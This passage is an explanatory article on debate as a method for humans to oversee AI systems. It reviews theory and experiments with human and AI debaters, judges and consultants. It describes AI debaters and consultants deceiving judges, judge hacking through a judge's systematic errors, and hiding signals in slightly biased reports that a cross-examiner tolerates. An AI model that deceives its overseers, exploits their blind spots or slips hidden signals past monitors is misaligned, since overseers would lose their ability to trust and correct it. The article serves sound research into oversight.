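| 2 | 513 to 1,024 | 12,700 + 13,100 | 12,800 + 13,100 |
| 3 | 513 to 768 | 6,300 + 6,400 | 6,400 + 6,400 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 599 and 600 | 52 + 47 | 52 + 147 |

After ten rounds, the debaters disagree about a single number. The judge looks up number 600, finds that it is 47, and declares Alice the winner. The judge has done 20 additions and looked up one number in total. A list of a million numbers would take only 20 rounds.

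Bob could split his error of 100 between the two halves, but he can't get rid of it without contradicting his own total. He is still defending a false sum whichever disputed half they continue with. Alice can always win by stating the true sums, if she knows them.

The judge has learned only that Bob's total is wrong. If both totals had been false, one of the debaters could still have won. The judge trusts Alice's total because Bob was trying to win and could have beaten a false total by giving the true one. This reasoning fails if Bob doesn't know the true sum, or if he would rather help Alice than win.

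### What a judge with limited time can decide

Irving and colleagues generalise this using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. What this judge can decide depends on the help it gets:

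- Without help, it can decide the problems in the class P, which are those it can solve by itself.
- If one AI system shows it a solution, it can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find.
- If two AI systems debate, and the number of rounds may also grow polynomially, it can decide the problems in PSPACE. These are all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

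To see where the third result comes from, call the question *q* and the judge's test *H*. If Alice makes one statement, the judge can find out whether there is a statement *x* that passes the test *H*(*q*, *x*). If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that passes whatever he says. A longer debate keeps alternating between the two:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses *x*₀ and *x*₂, and Bob chooses *x*₁. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win however Bob replies. By a known theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form with a suitable test *H*. So if both play perfectly, the judge only has to apply *H* to one finished debate to get the right answer.

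Debaters could even settle how many primes there are below 10¹⁰⁰ by repeatedly halving the range, as they halved the list. After about 330 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

But an honest debater would have to know the count. Computing it with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps, far more than any real computer could carry out. The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that someone can write the judge's test as an algorithm. Irving and colleagues therefore offer it only as an analogy for debates between real AI systems judged by people.

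Later theory relaxes the first assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the right answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited. A harder case is a long argument whose error neither side can find.

### Early experiments, with and without words

To test debate, the debaters must have some advantage over the judge. In 2018, AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge instead of ones who think better.

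In their own experiment, the judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two AI debaters that could see the whole digit took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game. Naming a digit in advance restricts the liar, much as Bob's earlier claims restrict him in the dispute over 1,024 numbers.

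Later experiments replaced the digit with a story from QuALITY, the collection that Bowman and colleagues also used. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for the right answer or a wrong one to questions about the stories. Each argument came with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

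The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any help they got. With the story alone, they were right about 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Quotations for both answers raised this to 72–74%. When the judges also saw the arguments, they were right 68–72% of the time, so adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy.

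Each writer had argued without seeing the other side's case, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers also gave judges up to five minutes per judgement and kept only the better half of the people they had tried out, which left 16. These judges gave the right answer 72% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments and 75% of the time with quotations alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments still made no difference.

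### Human debaters and the consultant

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) showed the judge only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 students from New York University's debate team. The researchers assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

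At the end, the judge gave a probability for each answer and received the score

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability she gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who continues twice and gives the right answer 90% scores about −0.25. If she gives it only 10%, she scores about −3.42, so confident mistakes are expensive.

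Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison to debate. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, the consultant. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. They meant this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which an AI has learned to convince its raters of false answers.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues did not measure judges' accuracy without help, but before reading any arguments, judges put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Because some questions were flawed, the researchers estimated that even a fully informed judge would score about 92.5%. The gap between debate and consultancy was barely statistically significant, and the researchers ran the two at partly different times with partly different people.

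Consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage out of a dishonest consultant. In almost half of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence or used it badly. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make fewer such mistakes and better consultants to hide evidence more skilfully. But better debaters would also be better at lying, and the researchers acknowledge that the dishonest side may have a strong strategy that their participants did not find.

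Judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. They averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average. Judges lost points for being too confident in some wrong answers and for every extra round.

Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 took over the arguing. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom responded to its opponent's points. It also lied poorly as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges notice a badly told lie but never lose all doubt about an honest consultant.

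### More persuasive AI debaters

A few months later, debates between AI systems did help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) mainly used GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and software checked their quotations against the story. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and selected the one that a model without access to the story rated most convincing.

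In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements about 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also judged without access to the story. The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones.

| Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
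| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% for people without help comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over it is approximate. For comparison, GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story.

People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In debates where the judge could not ask questions, people were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those judgements were right. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. This is surprising, because questions let a judge direct the debate to whatever she is unsure about.

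Khan and colleagues also tested how the judge's accuracy changes as debaters get better at winning. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using different ways of improving the arguments, and rated them in a tournament. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Selecting for persuasive arguments helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one, but it helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' earlier training had made them good at defending right answers, so as consultants they had more to gain from learning to defend wrong ones.

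Debaters who won more often also led judges to the truth more often. This result is attractive because developers can measure how often a debater wins without knowing which answer is true. However, Khan and colleagues selected arguments instead of training the debaters to win, and training would push debaters harder to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Khan and colleagues' debates also differed from Irving and colleagues' original proposal, in which debaters would choose their own answers and narrow their dispute to one point that the judge could settle. In the experiment, the debaters defended assigned answers and the judge weighed the whole transcript.

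### Did the judge need the arguments or only the quotations?

These experiments may show that judges do better when they see the relevant parts of a hidden story, but they may show little about whether debate exposes bad reasoning. Khan and colleagues' results support this interpretation. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding the debaters' arguments to the quotations helped the side with the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Parrish and colleagues had likewise found that quotations helped and arguments didn't.

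In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges did better with debaters than with consultants, even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. The difference is therefore not just due to how much text the judge sees. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that refutes him, but in a debate his opponent will try to quote it. This would help an evaluator judge claims about a long contract or a large set of records.

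But evaluators often have the information they need and miss a flaw in the reasoning. In the tram example, the evaluator could see every figure and only needed someone to tell her that the comparison ignored interest. An experiment in which the debaters' main advantage is having read a story the judge hasn't can't show how well debate would expose such flaws.

Quotations also need a source that the debaters can't alter. Khan and colleagues point out that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss. If nobody reveals the coin, debaters can't usefully debate whether it landed heads or tails.

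Researchers still regard hiding the story from the judge as a limitation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats this criticism and tests judges who already have a belief about the answer.

### A consultant who has to lie

Comparing debate with consultancy may also make debate look better than it is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) say consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*).

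Consider a judge who accepts 90% of what a consultant tells her, whether it is true or false. If the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, her accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

If the consultant instead defends the answer it believes, and is right 88% of the time, her accuracy is

0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 ≈ 80%.

She is just as gullible in both cases, but a debate that brought her to 75% would look much better than the first consultant and worse than the second.

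The second arrangement is closer to ordinary use. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But most chatbots are not instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time, as the consultant is here. In 2024, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a fairer comparison called *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes to be correct. The original version is still useful for showing how badly a judge could do if the AI were trying to deceive her.

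### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with and without text hidden from the judge. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, everyone had the same information. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were four language models, three of them weaker than the debaters, and no people took part.

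When the article was hidden, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was without help. But all of them did better still when they could simply read the article. On the text questions without a hidden article, the effect of debate compared with no help depended on the judge:

- GPT-3.5 did better with debate, though the evidence for this was modest (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
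- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, also did worse.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first two judges the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters it judged. On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

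Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task, including those without hidden text. But if the judge does about as well alone as with a debate, this may mean only that a consultant who often lies makes her less accurate. Judges' accuracy rose less with debaters' persuasiveness than it had in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and it showed no clear trend on the questions without hidden text.

The models might have been bad at judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models' training had prepared them mainly to answer questions directly, and that some training as judges would help. Developers had also trained the debaters to be honest, which could have made them worse at defending false answers and so distorted the results.

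To make the comparison with consultancy fairer, Kenton and colleagues also looked at open consultancy and a matching *open debate*, in which one debater argues for its preferred answer and the other must oppose it. They reused the existing conversations in which the assigned answer was also the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's direct answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

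Debate no longer led to higher overall accuracy. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and weaker judges were more accurate in consultancy. But judges in open consultancy were about equally likely to accept right and wrong answers. They rejected many more wrong answers in open debate, though they also rejected some more right ones.

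Which of the two is better depends on what the judgements are for. A user who wants as many correct answers as possible might prefer the consultant, or just accept the stronger model's answers. If developers use the judgements for training, they reward the model for every wrong answer the judge accepts, so they may be willing to reject some right answers to catch more wrong ones.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the rules of open debate. The second debater has to oppose the first even when the first is right, as it was on most of the questions. In the 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was free to agree and the judge saw the whole problem. The critic still helped in three of five pairings, so debate-like help can work without hiding text from the judge or making a debater argue against a correct answer.

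## Debate about facts on which the judge already has a belief

Judges usually have an opinion on claims about vaccines or the climate before the debate starts, whereas they have little reason to favor any particular answer about a story they haven't read. They may accept a weak argument because it fits their opinion, and a debater who can guess that opinion can choose arguments to suit it.

Even a correct belief can lead someone to misjudge a related claim. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who rightly believes that masks protect against COVID-19. She may misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks, perhaps because the claim sounds like an argument against masks.

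To study how debate changes existing beliefs, researchers ask judges for their answer before and after the debate. They can then count how many judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one and how many switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held views about COVID-19 in line with the scientific consensus, and half were sceptical of it. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles.

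Participants first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then either watched two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debate the claim or talked with a single GPT-4o consultant assigned to a random side. Both formats lasted three rounds. The AI systems had sources to cite, and participants could ask them questions. The table shows how often participants were right before and after, in 448 sessions of each kind.

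| Participants | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical participants. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that it beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream participants and only about five among sceptical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate's advantage was larger among mainstream participants because the consultant made them less accurate. The evidence that this advantage depends on people's beliefs is also weak (*p* = 0.13).

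The researchers added claims about climate change in the conference version of the paper. Across the two subjects, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points, with the COVID-19 result at the top of that range.

Debate also left people with more realistic confidence than consultancy did, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

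As in the hidden-story experiments, how debate compares with a consultant depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Participants were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. If they reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would be more accurate with it than with a debate.

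### Persuasion with and without an opponent

GPT-4o could easily mislead people when nobody argued back. In 76 consultancy sessions, a mainstream participant started with the right answer and GPT-4o, as the consultant, defended the wrong one. The participant switched to the wrong answer in about 60% of these sessions. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o defended the wrong answer and another defended the right one. Mainstream participants who started those debates with the right answer abandoned it about 13% of the time.

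A model that is very persuasive alone may be much less persuasive against an equal opponent. Suppose an AI system that argues alone can convince 80% of people of a claim, whether it is true or false. If two copies debate, judges might do no better than chance, or the honest copy might nearly always win because it can expose the other's mistakes. We can't tell which from the 80% figure, though it would be a good reason not to rely on a single AI adviser.

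For debate, it matters more whether being right helps a debater win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes judging a debate design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is. The benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues scores an oversight method by how much it favours truth-telling over deception. On either measure, more persuasive AI doesn't harm debate as long as the honest side gains at least as much as the dishonest side.

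### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows less about than COVID-19, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and mirror images of biological molecules. They analysed judgements from 507 people in five experiments, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

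For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of related specific statements. One false general belief is that nobody has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Someone who believes this will probably also believe that the United States funded research on supersonic airliners in the 1970s and then decided they weren't viable. The true statement in that pair is that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market.

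Participants chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the debate about airliners, one debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist. The debaters did not know what the participant believed.

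| Participants | Number | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, while consultancy made no significant difference. Yet consultancy raised people's average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

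### From below chance to slightly above it

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The debate group started below that because people with a false general belief usually chose the false specific statement, as the researchers had intended. If a debate only confused people and they guessed again, their accuracy would rise towards 50% without their learning anything, which could explain some of the improvement.

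This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people who started with the wrong answer switched more often than those who started with the right one. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched (35%), compared with four of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%). If they had been guessing again, the two percentages should have been about the same. The debates apparently gave people some reason to prefer the true statement.

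It is less clear that the debates made them good judges. They ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and someone answering by coin toss would get at least that many right about 9% of the time. Most people with a false general belief were still wrong after the debate.

The consultancy group started ten points higher than the debate group, partly because fewer of its members had a false general belief (40%, compared with 49%). The gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The better evidence for debate is that it corrected almost five times as many people as it misled, while the consultant misled slightly more people than it corrected.

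People's confidence after a debate was only a moderate guide to whether they were right. Carro and colleagues found that 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned. Another 89 participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate and 58.4% on the new one, but this difference could also be due to chance.

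No experts in these fields checked the statements. The questions were also simple in structure, requiring specialised facts rather than long reasoning, so the results may not carry over to harder problems.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

AI judges are much cheaper than human judges, so both teams tested whether AI could do the same job. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges profiles based on their human participants, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right in 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile.

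In that test, the debaters could also see the judge's profile and adapt their arguments to it. When the researchers hid the profile from them, the judges' accuracy was 77.3%, so there was no sign that the debaters used it to mislead. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and training might lead them to make more use of information about the judge.

After consultancies, the profiles raised the AI judges' agreement with the people they were meant to imitate from 52.2% to 64.7%. After debates, the profiles made little difference. GPT-4o agreed with the human participant 67.9% of the time without a profile and 66.1% with one. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which compares AI and human judges of debate speeches, reports that larger models can approximate individual human judgements in some respects but differ substantially from human judges in their overall behaviour.

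Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. Without any assigned belief, most of the larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could not help them much:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
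| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspected the same of an earlier Gemma model.

The researchers then instructed the judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate now significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o, by about seven points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by about ten. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief but fell from 13% to 8% with a false one.

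These assigned beliefs may not work like human ones. The researchers told the models to answer from a given point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief might have found the arguments weak, or it might have been trying to play its part. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information she lacks. That would explain why AI judges gained more in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the judges could not have known the answers.

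### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

A debater can also win by finding questions that the judge gets wrong, which is called *judge hacking*. In the dispute over 1,024 numbers, Alice and Bob narrowed their disagreement to number 600, which Alice correctly said was 47 and Bob said was 147. Suppose number 600 is smudged, so the judge reads it as 147, though she would read the other 1,023 correctly.

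The smudge would almost never matter if the dispute ended at a randomly chosen number, but Bob chooses where to put his error. If he knows about the smudge, he can put the whole error on number 600, and each round of the debate will lead towards it. The judge will then misread the number and declare Bob the winner, even though Alice told the truth throughout. She can't prevent this unless the rules let her challenge the judge's reading.

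A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well she would do against a debater who knows her weaknesses. Systematic errors, which she makes every time she meets a certain kind of question, are more dangerous than random slips, because a debater can't plan to exploit random slips and the judge can check her answer again. A false general belief, a preference for confident language, or a common misunderstanding of statistics could each cause many systematic errors.

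Hilton and Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Theoretical models of debate include a procedure for asking a person questions, typically the small ones at the ends of a branching argument. The paper discusses how a stronger protocol might partly compensate for that person's errors.

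Carro and colleagues did not test judge hacking directly, because their debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for false claims that the judge would be especially likely to accept. According to their summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that debate has to withstand this kind of search, and that a jury of different people might help. A debater can also learn judge hacking in training without being told to look for the judge's weaknesses.

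### Would a jury help?

A jury would stop Bob if most of its members could read the smudged number, but a jury of any size would be useless if the smudge fooled all of them.

To estimate the benefit of voting, Carro and colleagues sorted participants from three of their experiments into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. They formed the groups after collecting everyone's answers, so the members never met. In a simple majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people's votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in any of the human experiments.

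Most of this improvement came from the debates. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. Voting therefore seems to have added about four percentage points, or about seven when the votes were weighted by confidence.

Voting helped less in groups that shared a mistake. The weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, but only 44.4% of the time when most had started with the false one. The latter groups had improved greatly from 19.4% before the debate, but a debater who knew that a jury shared a false belief could still expect to win more often than not by arguing for the false answer.

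Discussing the debate did not help people further. In one experiment, small groups talked online for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Participants were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after. In another, each participant discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase could be due to chance.

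The researchers also had panels of three or seven AI judges discuss the debate. *Uniform* panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. *Diverse* panels drew on five models from three companies, and each judge had a different demographic profile. On every panel, the researchers instructed some judges to hold the true general belief and the others to hold the false one.

Judges tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, depending on which general belief they had been given.

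| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with the false belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On uniform panels, dissenters with the true belief gave way more often than those with the false belief, even though they had been more confident. On diverse panels, dissenters with the false belief gave way more often, though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of uniform seven-judge panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Requiring uniform three-judge panels to agree on an answer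 lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

We can't conclude that juries should be diverse, because the diverse panels differed in both their models and their profiles, and we don't know which of these helped. Carro and colleagues also did not test voting on diverse panels. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, as we would expect if the judges shared many of their errors. Using judges from different companies may not solve this, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make similar mistakes even when different companies built them.

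### Steering the judge with true evidence

So far, the danger has been that the judge reaches the wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater that deserves to win and does so with true evidence, but chooses that evidence to influence the judge's other beliefs.

They give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and there are many ways to show it. One debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks evidence that points to this. For instance, it might describe the rusted bolts and missed inspections but leave out an equally serious design fault. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but she may also blame the maintenance company, even though nobody asked her to decide who was at fault.

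The opponent has little reason to object, because it is arguing that the bridge is safe and a design fault would only strengthen the case that it is unsafe. The judge's verdict is right and every statement is true, so a test that measures only these things would reveal no problem.

Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version of this. A debater reports a probability at each step of a long calculation, and a cross-examiner challenges any report that is too far from its own estimate. Honest estimates vary slightly, so the cross-examiner has to tolerate small differences. The debater can use this tolerance to signal whether a hidden hypothesis is true, by making all its reports slightly too high if it is and slightly too low if it isn't.

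To see why this works in a simplified case, suppose the true probability at every step is 50%, honest estimates are typically off by three points, and the cross-examiner objects only to much larger errors. The debater adds one point to each report. Nobody could detect this in a single report, but over 100 steps the random error in the average is typically only about 0.3 points (3/√100), so the extra point is easy to detect.

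In Holland and colleagues' model, the information the debater can convey grows at least in proportion to

Δ²*T*

until it reaches a limit, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps. A shift half as large therefore needs about four times as many steps to convey the same amount. As long as the shift is small enough, the debater's chance of winning stays nearly the same.

Holland and colleagues propose using the same averaging to expose the debater, by letting the cross-examiner also challenge the average error over the last *W* reports. The smallest steady shift that this check can reliably catch is proportional to 1/√*W*, so checking 100 reports together can catch shifts a tenth the size of those caught by checking one at a time. The judge has to do more work to settle such a challenge, and the check only covers this way of sending a signal.

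This check would be hard to apply to the bridge. There is no true number from which a choice of evidence deviates, so someone would have to decide what a balanced selection looks like. Holland and colleagues also measure only how much the judge could learn about the hidden hypothesis, not whether a person would notice the hint or believe it. A judge might be glad to know about poor maintenance if it really was the cause. But a debater could give her the same impression when maintenance wasn't the cause, using only true statements about an unsafe bridge.

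## Debates in which neither side can find the error

A debater can win with a false argument even when the judge makes no mistakes. In the dispute over 1,024 numbers, Alice won because she knew the true sums. If she had known only that Bob's total was wrong, she would have had to guess which half of the list to dispute. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem when they tested debate on physics questions, with people in place of the AI debaters.

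### Physics debates between people

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran in late 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating cube displaces its own weight of water. Two people who understood the physics argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

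The early debates were free exchanges of short messages. They were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In a debate about melting icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied. Her opponent asked what she meant by "varying" and then asked his own question. Other dishonest debaters made claims that were individually true but set up the problem in a misleading way.

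The researchers responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. A debater could accept an objection or contest it. The next round dealt with only one contested objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano added a standing question about whether the claims in a round support the answer, so that the honest debater could also attack a set of true but misleading claims.

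Narrow rounds made the problem of ambiguous language worse. Suppose Bob argues that the water level falls because the bubble makes the ice cube lighter. If he means lighter than a solid cube of the same size, the claim is true but doesn't support his answer. If he means lighter than the water the cube displaces, the claim would support his answer but is false. Bob can switch between the two meanings depending on what Alice attacks.

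*Cross-examination* prevents this. Alice puts her question ("Lighter than what?") to a copy of Bob, saved at the moment he made the claim. The copy has no record of which part of the argument came up next, so it can't choose the meaning that suits that part, and Alice can quote its answer to the judge. With an AI debater, developers can run the model again without the later messages. The human debaters needed a substitute, such as a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that claim. In theory, cross-examination extends what a debate can settle, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

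The researchers also had to change how they scored probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever figure was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater does about 0.02 points worse in those cases but about 5.3 points better in the other 2%, so she scores higher on average.

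None of these rules helped when a debater made an argument too large for either side to check.

### One false step in 1,000

Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Both may know that the conclusion is false.

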